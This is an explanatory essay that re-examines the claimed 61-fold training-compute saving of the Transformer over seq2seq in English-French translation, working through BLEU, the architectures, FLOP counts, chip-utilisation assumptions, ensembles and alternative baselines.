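# The 61-fold saving in training compute from seq2seq to the Transformer in machine translation

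## The claim, the two translation systems and the benchmark

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over many examples until its output is good enough. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and a better network design can reduce it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, published in May 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI estimated that the Transformer needed 61 times less training compute than seq2seq to reach the same score on one public test of English-to-French translation. Seq2seq is a Google system from 2014, and the Transformer is a network design that researchers mostly at Google published in 2017.

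The efficiency factor is the older system's training compute divided by the newer one's. Here it is 61, so the Transformer reached the seq2seq score with about 1.6 percent of the compute. The two systems are three years apart, and a factor of 61 is just under six doublings, which gives the six-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown list beside it.

The 61-fold figure measures the saving in compute when repeating an old result. Seq2seq scored 34.8 on the test in 2014. The larger version of the Transformer scored 41 or slightly higher by 2017, and *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports 43.2. The 61-fold figure does not include this improvement in scores. Nobody tested how much compute seq2seq would have needed to reach 41, and Hernandez and Brown warn that such comparisons sometimes give an astronomical number without much meaning.

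### Holding the score constant

The idea comes from older parts of computer science. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes on the order of n log n operations on average to sort a list of n items, while many simpler methods take on the order of n². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million operations compared with a trillion. Both methods return the same sorted list, so it is fair to compare their operation counts.

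Neural networks give approximate answers, and there is no clean measure of how hard a problem like translation is. Researchers therefore mostly report progress as a higher score, without the compute used to reach it. Hernandez and Brown point out that these gains are hard to add up, because units differ between tasks and equal gains on the same scale can differ in significance. Going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy, for example, is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. They instead fix the score and compare the compute needed to reach it. When OpenAI announced the work, it defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability.

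Only the score is fixed, though. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of the most efficient systems, set the translation target at 34.8 and placed no restrictions on training data, while entrants for the image-recognition targets could use only one dataset. A team that reached 34.8 sooner because it had better text would get the same credit as a team with a better network. This is a fairly loose sense of "algorithmic", which matters here because the two systems trained on different data.

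The saving is counted in operations rather than dollars because training also gets cheaper when chips improve, cloud providers cut their prices and engineers keep the chips busier. On one image-recognition target that Hernandez and Brown discuss, contest entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold, and over a longer period. Training time also depends on the hardware. OpenAI rated the chips behind seq2seq at 3.5 trillion operations per second, and the Transformer's inventors rated theirs at 9.5 trillion, so a comparison in hours would mix the Transformer's savings with those from faster chips. Hernandez and Brown also exclude gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips, and they count only the final training run, without the experiments that led up to it.

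Compute is counted in FLOPs, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000 × 1,000 table of parameters takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, so about two million FLOPs. Training takes more than that for each example, because the forward pass, which produces a prediction, is followed by a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 survey of training compute from which Hernandez and Brown took their seq2seq figure, multiplies the FLOPs in the forward pass by three to cover both passes. For large totals OpenAI uses the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations done in one day at 10^15 per second, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. A footnote to the survey, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*,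 compares this unit to the kilowatt-hour. Both are a rate multiplied by a time, which gives an amount.

### BLEU and the WMT'14 task

The score is BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed it in their 2002 paper *BLEU* as a quick substitute for human judges, whose evaluations can take months. It measures what share of the words and short runs of words in a machine's output also occur in the reference, a human translation of the same sentence.

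Counting how many output words occur in a reference can give a bad translation a perfect score. Papineni and colleagues imagine a system that outputs "the" seven times where a reference reads "The cat is on the mat". Every output word occurs in the reference, so the score is 7/7. To prevent this, they cap the credit for a word at the number of times it occurs in a single reference. "The" occurs twice, so the score falls to 2/7. The output scores zero for word pairs because "the the" does not occur in the reference.

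BLEU combines four such fractions, p₁ to p₄, for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, each taken over the whole test set:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference. BP equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. An output 10 percent shorter than the reference therefore loses about 10 percent of its score. In a hypothetical example, an output of the same length as the reference that matched 67 percent of single words, 42 percent of pairs, 29 percent of triples and 18 percent of four-word runs would score 0.348. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100 and write 34.8.

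A BLEU score has meaning only in comparison with other scores on the same test with the same references, ideally from the same scoring program. A score of 34.8 does not mean that a third of the sentences are right. In the 2002 experiments, a human translator scored 34.68 against four reference translations and 25.71 against two. The seq2seq researchers rescored the best system of 2014 with their own script and got 37.0, while the official site listed 35.8.

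The test, WMT'14, comes from the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They took about 1,500 sentences from English news stories and about 1,500 from French ones and had professionals translate each set into the other language, for a total of 3,003 sentence pairs. For training, they supplied five collections of French–English text, from sources such as the United Nations and the European Parliament, totalling about 40.8 million sentence pairs. WMT's *Translation task* page separates "constrained" entrants, who used only the supplied text, from those who added significant data of their own.

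The workshop's organisers considered automatic scores "an imperfect substitute for human assessments" and based the official ranking on human judgements. The seq2seq and Transformer teams used the test set outside the workshop's competition, and the 61-fold comparison measures translation quality only by BLEU, an automatic score.

### Seq2seq

A translation system has to turn one sequence of words into another that may differ in length and order. The usual tool in 2014 was the recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and carries a state, a list of numbers, from each word to the next. In the simplest version the new state is

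h_t = sigm(W_hx x_t + W_hh h_(t−1))

where x_t is a list of numbers standing for the current word, the W's are tables of parameters, and sigm squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each state depends on the one before, so the steps have to run in order. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train when related words lie far apart. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that copes better with such distances.

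Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, joined two LSTMs end to end. The English sentence goes into the first of them backwards, last word first. Each word becomes a list of 1,000 numbers and passes through four layers of 1,000 cells. When the sentence is finished, the state of those four layers, 8,000 numbers, is all that the rest of the system gets, whether the sentence had five words or fifty. The second LSTM, also of four layers, starts from that state and assigns a probability to each of 80,000 French words as the opening word of the translation. The word chosen becomes the input for the next step, and this continues until the network produces an end-of-sentence marker. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the steps:

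p(y₁, …, y_T′ | x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(y_t | v, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

Here the x's are the English words, the y's are the French words, and v is the 8,000-number state. Training raises this probability for the human translations in the data. To translate a new sentence, the system keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step (twelve for the best result) and extends them all.

Reversing the word order of the source sentences raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation, but they suspected that reversal helps because it puts the first English words close to the first French ones, which makes it easier for training to get started. The average distance between matching words stays the same.

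A single network trained by Sutskever and colleagues scored 30.59, below the 33.30 of their baseline, a phrase-based system that used the statistical methods then standard. To beat the baseline, they trained five networks, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and combined their predictions. This ensemble scored 34.81, the result the Transformer had to match.

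### The Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need*. They kept an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, but built both around attention, which earlier systems had mostly added to a recurrent network.

*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a blog post by one of the architecture's inventors, explains attention with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The meaning of "bank" becomes clear only at the last word. A recurrent network has to carry information about "bank" through every word in between. With attention, the network compares "bank" directly with every other word in the sentence and gives each a weight. It then builds a new representation of "bank" as a weighted average, in which "river" can have a large weight.

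In detail, every position in the sentence produces three lists of numbers, its query, its key and its value. The network multiplies the query of one position with the keys of all positions to get a score for each, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that position is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of a whole sentence stacked into tables Q, K and V, the operation is

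Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The base version of the Transformer does this eight times in parallel in every attention step, with different parameters, so that different "heads" can pick up different relations between words. After attention, each position goes separately through a small ordinary network. The encoder has six such layers, and so does the decoder, whose layers also attend to the encoder's output. The decoder can therefore consult every source position at every step, where seq2seq has only its 8,000 numbers. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add a numerical pattern to each word that encodes its position.

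The Transformer does not have to finish one position before starting the next, so it can process all positions of a training sentence at once. It can do this for the French side too, because the correct translation is already available in training. A mask hides the later words from each position so that the network cannot simply copy the answer. The network has to work word by word only when it translates a new sentence.

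### Fewer operations and busier chips

Uszkoreit says the Transformer "requires less computation to train" and suits modern hardware much better. Both advantages make training faster, but only the saving in computation belongs in the factor of 61.

Seq2seq itself shows the difference. On one graphics processor (GPU) it got through about 1,700 words per second. Sutskever and colleagues spread the network over eight, with one GPU for each layer and four for the final choice among 80,000 words, and reached 6,300, which is 3.7 times the speed from eight times the hardware. Had they kept all eight chips as busy as the single one, the ten days of training would have shrunk to fewer than five. The number of operations would have been exactly the same. The Transformer's parallel processing is a gain of this sort. It saves time and money, and in a strict count of operations it is worth nothing. (Vaswani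 and colleagues estimated their operations from training time and an assumed chip speed, so in practice the separation is only as good as that assumption.)

Training takes fewer operations if the network does less arithmetic per word or needs to train on fewer words to reach the target score. Vaswani and colleagues compare the arithmetic in single layers. For a sentence of n words and a representation of d numbers per word, an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd². With 30 words and d = 512, attention takes about 17 times fewer operations by this estimate. But the small network that follows each attention step also takes on the order of nd² operations, so a complete Transformer layer doesn't obviously take fewer than a recurrent one. Training on fewer words looks like a more promising way to save operations. A signal between two distant words passes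 through up to n steps in a recurrent layer but only a fixed number with attention, and Vaswani and colleagues expect shorter paths to make such connections easier to learn. If they're right, the network should need less training to reach a given score, which would reduce the operation count.

### Specifications

Hernandez and Brown compared the base Transformer with seq2seq and, separately, the big Transformer with GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system.

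| | Seq2seq (2014) | Transformer (base, 2017) | Transformer (big, 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two LSTMs of 4 layers, 1,000 cells per layer | 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers, 512 numbers per position | 6 and 6 layers, 1,024 numbers per position |
| Parameters | 384 million, of which 64 million recurrent | 65 million* | 213 million* |
| Vocabulary | 160,000 English and 80,000 French words | 32,000 word pieces | 32,000 word pieces |
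| Training data | 12 million sentence pairs (304 million English and 348 million French words) | 36 million sentence pairs | 36 million sentence pairs |
| Length of training | 7.5 passes through the data (epochs) | 100,000 steps of about 25,000 source and 25,000 target tokens | 300,000 steps of the same size |
| Hardware and time | 8 GPUs, about ten days | 8 P100 GPUs, 12 hours | 8 P100 GPUs, 3.5 days |
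| BLEU, English–French | 30.59 (one model), 34.81 (ensemble of five) | 38.1 | 41.8 or 41.0 |

*For the English–German versions, whose vocabulary is slightly larger.

The figures in the seq2seq column are for a single network, except for the ensemble's score. Of that network's 384 million parameters, 320 million are in the embeddings, which turn words into numbers, and the softmax, which turns numbers back into probabilities for French words. The rest are in the recurrent connections. Word pieces are fragments of words, so a system that uses them can split a rare name into familiar parts. Seq2seq instead replaces any word outside its vocabulary with an "unknown" symbol, which lowers its BLEU score.

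The two scores for the big model come from different versions of the same paper. The version in the 2017 conference proceedings gives 41.0 in both the results table and the discussion. A later version gives 41.8 in the abstract and the table but still 41.0 in the discussion. The base model's score is 38.1 in both versions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with seq2seq. But 38.1 is more than three points above the target of 34.8, so the full 12-hour run overstates the compute the Transformer needed. The relevant figure is the compute it had used when it passed the target.

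## How the factor of 61 was calculated

For translation, Hernandez and Brown trained nothing themselves. They combined three numbers in an appendix:

4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

The numerator is an estimate of the FLOPs used to train seq2seq. The denominator is 6.6 × 10^17 FLOPs. This is the estimated 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs for the base Transformer's whole training run, multiplied by 0.20, the fraction of that run after which the Transformer had matched seq2seq.

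### The 20 percent point

Vaswani and colleagues published only final scores, so the 20 percent figure comes from unpublished learning curves, which plot the score against the amount of training. Hernandez and Brown thank Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's inventors, for reading the relevant points off the curves. They give the figure as "around 20%", and nobody else can check it without the curves. The factor would be 81 if the true share were 15 percent, and 48 if it were 25 percent.

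Twenty percent of the run is 20,000 steps, or about two and a half hours on eight chips. Counting only those steps is fair because a run planned for 20,000 steps would have gone the same way. Vaswani and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, with a formula that depends only on the step number. The rate rises for 4,000 steps and then falls with the inverse square root of the step number. Many training runs instead lower the rate on a schedule tied to the planned end, so stopping one early gives a worse result than planning a short run.

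For seq2seq, by contrast, the calculation includes the entire training run. Hernandez and Brown point out this problem in their image-recognition result. Their baseline there, the 2012 network AlexNet, came within 0.4 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped at that point, the measured saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Seq2seq may also have neared its final performance before the end of its 7.5 passes, but there is no published learning curve to show it.

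### The seq2seq estimate

Hernandez and Brown attribute the figure of 4.0 × 10^19 to "AI and Compute", their name for OpenAI's 2018 survey of training compute. The survey doesn't contain that number. It has two estimates for seq2seq, each about a fifth as large.

One estimate starts from the hardware. Training took about ten days on eight GPUs. Sutskever and colleagues don't name the model, and OpenAI assumed the K20, which NVIDIA (2013), its maker, rates at 3.52 trillion operations per second. Chips rarely run at their rated speed, so OpenAI also assumed a utilisation of 33 percent, utilisation being the share of the rated speed that a training run achieves:

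10 days × 86,400 seconds × 8 GPUs × 3.52 × 10^12 × 0.33 ≈ 8.0 × 10^18 FLOPs

The hardware estimate is 0.093 petaflop/s-days. The other estimate counts operations by multiplying 652 million English and French words, 0.38 billion multiply-adds per word, two FLOPs per multiply-add, a factor of three for the forward and backward passes, and 7.5 epochs. The product is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 0.129 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI mistakenly gives it as 0.085 petaflop/s-days, which is close to the hardware estimate but about a third too low.

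The table that accompanied OpenAI's 2020 announcement links these estimates to the 4.0 × 10^19. It lists 465 teraflop/s-days for "Seq2Seq (Ensemble)", a teraflop/s-day being a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day. Five times 0.093 petaflop/s-days is exactly 465 teraflop/s-days, and 465 teraflop/s-days is 4.0 × 10^19 FLOPs. Neither the appendix nor the table mentions a multiplication by five, so this is an inference from the numbers, but the label and the five LSTMs in the ensemble leave little room for another explanation. (The same table rounds the Transformer's 7.6 teraflop/s-days to 8. Dividing 465 by 8 gives 58, which is why the table's own entries don't quite reproduce its factor of 61.)

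Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of training compute, lists 5.6 × 10^19 FLOPs for seq2seq. That is five times the corrected product of OpenAI's factors, so Epoch AI probably redid the multiplication and counted all five networks. With Epoch AI's figure as the numerator, the factor would be 85.

### Five networks or one

The ensemble accounts for a factor of five in the 61. With the compute of one LSTM in the numerator, the result is

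8.0 × 10^18 / 6.6 × 10^17 ≈ 12

One LSTM scored only 30.59, though, while the Transformer had reached 34.8 by the 20 percent point, so 12 is a lower bound on the saving over these LSTMs, given OpenAI's estimates of their compute. The factor would still be above 12 if the target were lowered to 30.59, because the Transformer presumably passed that score earlier in its run. In Sutskever and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of two LSTMs scored 33.27, still short of the target, and the compute for two networks gives a factor of 24.

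One reason to count all five networks is that the target score of 34.81 BLEU is the ensemble's, and nobody reached it with fewer of these networks. But an ensemble is an inefficient way to raise BLEU. Its members all learn the same task from the same sentences, and going from two networks to five added only about a point and a half. A larger or better-tuned single LSTM might have reached 34.8 with less than five times the compute of one of these networks. Sutskever and colleagues described their system as "relatively unoptimized". The factor of five therefore partly reflects how they chose to use compute in 2014, and should not be credited entirely to the Transformer's design.

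All five runs count as final training runs, since each produced a part of the system that was scored. The calculation leaves out earlier experiments, of which the Transformer had many. According to the contribution note in Vaswani and colleagues' paper, Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants". Sutskever and colleagues also trained other versions, including shallower networks and one that read the English sentences forwards. Neither team published the compute for its whole project, so it is unknown whether including it would raise or lower the factor.

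### The Transformer estimate

For the base model, Vaswani and colleagues multiplied 12 hours on eight P100 GPUs by their assumed chip speed of 9.5 trillion operations per second:

12 hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs

This calculation has no factor for utilisation. Vaswani and colleagues call the 9.5 trillion an estimate of "sustained" capacity, but NVIDIA rates the P100 at a maximum of 9.3 or 10.6 trillion single-precision operations per second, depending on how the chip connects to the rest of the machine. The assumed speed is therefore about 102 or 90 percent of the maximum. Real training runs are well below that, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives around 30 percent as typical utilisation with several GPUs and describes anything above 75 percent as very unlikely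 even with one.

OpenAI had made the adjustment two years earlier, in its 2018 survey, which gives 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOPs, for the Transformer paper. Vaswani and colleagues report three times as much for the big model, 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs, so OpenAI apparently calculated its figure from the big model's training time, assuming its usual utilisation of a third.

The appendix of 2020 therefore divides a discounted estimate by an undiscounted one. Seq2seq gets credit for idle chips and the Transformer doesn't. Applying 33 percent to both gives

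4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 0.33 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 184

With this correction alone, the saving would be three times what Hernandez and Brown estimated. But the correction is valid only if both teams kept their chips equally busy, which is doubtful because seq2seq trained only 3.7 times faster on eight GPUs than on one.

### Counting operations on both sides

Both papers describe their networks in enough detail to count the arithmetic without any assumption about chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives convenient rules for this. Looking up a word's embedding takes no FLOPs, since the computer only fetches a row from a table. An LSTM layer with N inputs and M cells takes 8 × (N + M) × M FLOPs per word, or 4 × (N + M) × M multiply-adds.

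In seq2seq, N and M are both 1,000, so a layer takes 8 million multiply-adds and four layers take 32 million. That is the cost of an English word. A French word goes through four layers as well, and then the network scores all 80,000 words of its French vocabulary, which takes another 1,000 × 80,000 = 80 million, for a total of 112 million. For one LSTM:

- one forward pass through the data: 304 million × 32 million + 348 million × 112 million ≈ 4.87 × 10^16 multiply-adds
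- whole run: 4.87 × 10^16 × 2 × 3 × 7.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPs

Five of them come to 1.1 × 10^19. OpenAI's count was much higher because it used 0.38 billion multiply-adds for every word, which is about the number of parameters in the network. Most of those parameters are embeddings, and each word passes through only its own language's half of the network. The average over both languages is about 75 million multiply-adds per word.

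For the base Transformer it is easiest to count per pair of tokens, one English and one French, since each step processes about 25,000 of each. The count for one pair is:

- encoder: 6 layers × (4 × 512 × 512 for attention + 2 × 512 × 2,048 for the small network) ≈ 18.9 million multiply-adds
- decoder: 6 layers × (8 × 512 × 512 for its two attention steps + 2 × 512 × 2,048) ≈ 25.2 million
- scoring the 32,000 word pieces: 512 × 32,000 ≈ 16.4 million

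The total is about 60 million. Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values adds only about 1 percent for sentences of 30 tokens. The first fifth of the run then takes

60.4 million × 2 × 3 × 25,000 pairs × 20,000 steps ≈ 1.8 × 10^17 FLOPs

Both calculations can be checked against the reported parameter counts. The recurrent weight matrices of the two LSTMs have 64 million parameters in total, which matches the reported number. The Transformer's weight matrices have 63 million with the English–German vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the reported 65 million.

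Dividing 1.1 × 10^19 by 1.8 × 10^17 gives a ratio of about 60 for the ensemble. The ratio for one LSTM is about 12. Both nearly match the results from the hardware estimates, but only by luck, because Hernandez and Brown's numerator is 3.7 times the counted one and their denominator is 3.6 times the counted one, so the two overestimates cancel.

The counts also imply a utilisation for each system. For the Transformer it is 28 percent of the speed Vaswani and colleagues assumed, close to the usual value. For seq2seq it is about 9 percent, if the chips were K20s. The reported speeds give a similar figure. At 1,700 words per second, a single K20 would have run at about 22 percent utilisation, and spreading the network over eight chips for a speed-up of only 3.7 would have reduced this to about 10 percent. The factor of 184 is therefore too high, because it was calculated with 33 percent utilisation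 for seq2seq, which probably achieved less than a third of that.

In a worked example for the big Transformer, Epoch AI counts 7.0 × 10^18 FLOPs, about 30 percent of the figure that Vaswani and colleagues report. The example mistakenly uses 64 as the width of the input to each attention head, where the paper specifies 1,024. Correcting the width raises the count to 9.4 × 10^18, or 41 percent of the reported figure. Either way, the reported hardware figures for the Transformer are more than twice as high as the count.

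The saving is roughly the product of three factors. For each French word, seq2seq did about 140 million multiply-adds (including its share of the English side), 2.3 times the Transformer's 60 million per pair of tokens. Each LSTM processed 2.6 billion French words in training, 5.2 times the 500 million French tokens that the Transformer needed. Multiplying 2.3 by 5.2 gives 12, and multiplying by the five LSTMs gives 60. The units differ slightly because the Transformer's tokens are word pieces, which are often shorter than words, so the real difference in text is somewhat larger and the difference in arithmetic per word somewhat smaller. At around 29 French words per sentence, as in the seq2seq data, the Transformer had seen less than half of the 36 million sentence pairs in its training data when it reached the target.

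### The alternatives side by side

Only the first row gives a published factor. The others are new calculations from the inputs above, rounded at the end.

| Accounting | Seq2seq (FLOPs) | Transformer up to 34.8 BLEU (FLOPs) | Factor | Doubling time over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6.6 × 10^17 | 61 | 6.1 months |
| Same, with one LSTM | 8.0 × 10^18 | 6.6 × 10^17 | 12 | 10.0 months |
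| Epoch AI's value for seq2seq | 5.6 × 10^19 | 6.6 × 10^17 | 85 | 5.6 months |
| 33% utilisation on both sides | 4.0 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^17 | 184 | 4.8 months |
| Same, with one LSTM | 8.0 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^17 | 37 | 6.9 months |
| Operations counted on both sides | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 60 | 6.1 months |
| Same, with one LSTM | 2.2 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^17 | 12 | 10.0 months |

The rows with counted operations deserve the most weight because they don't require guesses about the chips or how fully the chips were used, but they still depend on the unpublished 20 percent.

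### From the factor to a doubling time

A doubling time converts the factor into a rate:

doubling time = period / log₂(factor)

A factor of 61 is 5.93 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 61). Over 36 months, that is one doubling every 6.1 months, which Hernandez and Brown round to 6. A factor of 12 over the same 36 months is about 3.6 doublings, or one every 10 months.

The seq2seq preprint came out on 10 September 2014 and the Transformer preprint on 12 June 2017, so the interval was 33 months rather than three years. Using 33 months shortens the doubling time to 5.6 months. OpenAI's table dates the two systems to 10 January 2014 and 12 January 2017. The days and years match the preprints, so the months look like data-entry errors, which lengthen the interval to three years.

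An error in the factor causes a much smaller percentage error in the doubling time, because halving the factor removes only one doubling. If the true factor were 30.5, there would be 4.9 doublings instead of 5.9, and the doubling time would rise from 6.1 to 7.3 months. An error in the period changes the doubling time by the same percentage. Using 33 months instead of 36 shortens it by 8 percent, as much as raising the factor from 61 to nearly 90 would.

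The inputs are rough. OpenAI aimed to be correct "within a factor 2-3" in its 2018 estimates. An error of up to threefold in the seq2seq figure alone would put the factor anywhere from 20 to about 180, but the doubling time would still be between 4.8 and 8.3 months. By the operation count, the seq2seq figure is off by a factor of 3.7, slightly outside OpenAI's range. The factor of 61 still roughly holds only because the Transformer figure is off by nearly the same amount in the same direction.

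## Other baselines, and what produced the saving

The factor also depends on which older system the Transformer has to match. Hernandez and Brown list a second comparison on the same test, between the big Transformer and GNMT, the deep LSTM network with attention that Google published in September 2016. The target is GNMT's score of 39.92:

1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) = 9

They give the period as one year and the doubling time as four months. Their appendix describes the 68 percent as the point where the base model reached the seq2seq level. This must be a mistake, because the calculation uses the big model's compute and the base model never scored above 38.1.

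The numerator is a hardware estimate from Vaswani and colleagues that matches six days on 96 K80 GPUs, at an assumed 2.8 trillion operations per second each. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives six days as the training time for the basic model, which scored 38.95 BLEU. Another three days of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for sampled translations that overlapped with the reference, raised the score to 39.92. The estimate apparently excludes those three days. If they used the same 96 GPUs, including them would make the factor 13. It's unclear whether the extra point means better translations. In an ensemble of eight networks, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a six-point scale.

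Counting operations changes this comparison much more than it changed the one with seq2seq. GNMT has nine LSTM passes in its encoder and eight in its decoder, with 1,024 cells each, and a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. It needs about 210 million multiply-adds per pair of tokens, nearly the same as for the big Transformer. GNMT trained for two million steps of 128 sentence pairs, which is 7.7 billion pairs of tokens at 30 per sentence, and the big Transformer trained on 7.5 billion. The two full runs took nearly the same amount of computation, about 9.5 × 10^18 FLOPs each. Stopping the Transformer after 68 percent of its run gives a saving of about 1.5-fold.

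Two things could raise this number. The reinforcement learning drew 15 sample translations per sentence and may have taken more operations than the rest of the run. GNMT also trained as 12 copies in parallel, and the count assumes that a step means one batch on one copy. If every copy processed a batch at each step, the total would be 12 times higher, but this would require the chips to have run at more than 80 percent of their assumed speed, which is very unlikely. A large part of the factor of 9 is probably better use of the chips, which a measure of algorithmic efficiency should exclude.

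### Final training costs in French and German

Vaswani and colleagues also compared their model with other systems from 2016 and 2017. One of these, ConvS2S, uses convolutions, which combine each word with nearby words. Another, the mixture-of-experts model, contains many subnetworks but uses only a few for each input. All the training compute figures are estimates based on the hardware used.

| System | French BLEU | French FLOPs | German BLEU | German FLOPs |
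|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| ConvS2S | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Mixture of experts | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| GNMT ensemble | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer (base) | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer (big) | 41.8 or 41.0 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

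The ratio of two systems' training compute equals the saving only if their scores are equal, which is not the case for any pair compared here. When the newer system scored higher, it passed the older score before the end of its run, so the ratio is a lower bound on the saving. When it scored lower, it would have needed more compute to match the older score, so the ratio overstates the saving.

In German, the base Transformer beat every other system, so its ratios of 2.9 against ConvS2S, 6 against the mixture of experts and 7 against GNMT are lower bounds on the saving. In French it lost to all of them, so its ratios, from 36 to 364, are too high. The big model's French ratios against the single networks are 5 to 6.5, which are again lower bounds. In German the big model used as much training compute as GNMT and more than twice as much as ConvS2S, but it scored over three points higher than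 either, so these ratios understate the saving. Depending on which rows are compared, the same table gives ratios from 0.4 to 364.

One rough way to compare the models is to assume that a Transformer's French BLEU score rises linearly with the logarithm of its compute between the base and big models. If the big model's score is 41.8, a Transformer would match the single networks in the table with 10 to 16 times less compute, and the ensembles with nearly 70 times less. If it is 41.0, the range for the single networks is 7 to 13 times. Dividing BLEU by compute doesn't help, because each further point takes more compute than the last. By that measure, the base Transformer would be six times as good as the big one.

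Seq2seq was also an ensemble, and comparing the Transformer with just one of its LSTMs reduces the saving from 61-fold to 12-fold. In French, eight copies of GNMT took eight times as much compute as one and scored 1.2 points higher, whereas the big Transformer took seven times as much as the base model and scored at least 2.9 points higher. In German, however, the eight copies added 1.7 points and the bigger Transformer only 1.1, so ensembles were not always the worse use of extra compute.

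### Why an early baseline raises the factor

Scores rise quickly at the start of training and then flatten. The first system to reach a score usually gets there on the flat part of its curve, at the end of its full run, while a later, better system passes the same score on the steep part. The base Transformer matched seq2seq after 20 percent of its run. The big Transformer matched GNMT after 68 percent of its run, and its full run used seven times as much compute as the base model's.

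Recurrent networks also improved a great deal between 2014 and 2017. In *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016) reached 36.3 BLEU with one LSTM network and no attention. A single seq2seq-type network had therefore passed the five-network ensemble a year before the Transformer came out. Comparing only the original seq2seq model with the Transformer counts this progress as part of the Transformer's saving. The size of that part is unknown because nobody has published how much compute the deeper LSTM needed to reach 34.8.

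### What else changed between 2014 and 2017

The Transformer differed from seq2seq in its training data, vocabulary and training methods as well as its architecture. Several papers measured the effects of these differences on LSTMs, mostly in BLEU rather than compute. A 2014 result from Sutskever and colleagues gives a rough way to convert between the two. They gained 1.5 BLEU by using five networks instead of two, which took 2.5 times the training compute.

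Seq2seq was trained on 12 million sentence pairs and the Transformer on 36 million. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, trained LSTMs of the seq2seq design on both sets. A single six-layer network scored 30.4 when trained on the smaller set and 31.5 when trained on the larger, and ensembles of eight scored 34.1 and 35.6. The networks trained on the larger set also had a vocabulary of 80,000 French words instead of 40,000, so the extra data account for only part of the gain. The smaller set was a cleaned selection, and more text does not always help. When *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* added 129 million filtered pairs from the web to the usual 36 million, the French score fell from 43.2 to 42.1.

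The amount of text also affects the 61-fold saving through repetition. The Transformer reached the target before it had seen any sentence pair twice, while seq2seq went through its data seven and a half times, and a network usually learns less from a repeated sentence than from a new one.

Seq2seq also lost points through its "unknown" symbols. Luong and colleagues trained their LSTMs to link each of these symbols to a source word, then replaced the symbol with a dictionary translation or a copy of that word. This added 1.6 to 1.9 points with the 80,000-word French vocabulary that seq2seq used, and 2.3 to 2.8 with the smaller one, for little extra training compute. Two of the original LSTMs scored 33.27 together, so 1.6 more points would have put them just above the 34.81 that all five scored. Training two networks instead of five would reduce the 61-fold saving to about 24-fold. Handling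 rare words could therefore account for a factor of 2.5 without any change to the network.

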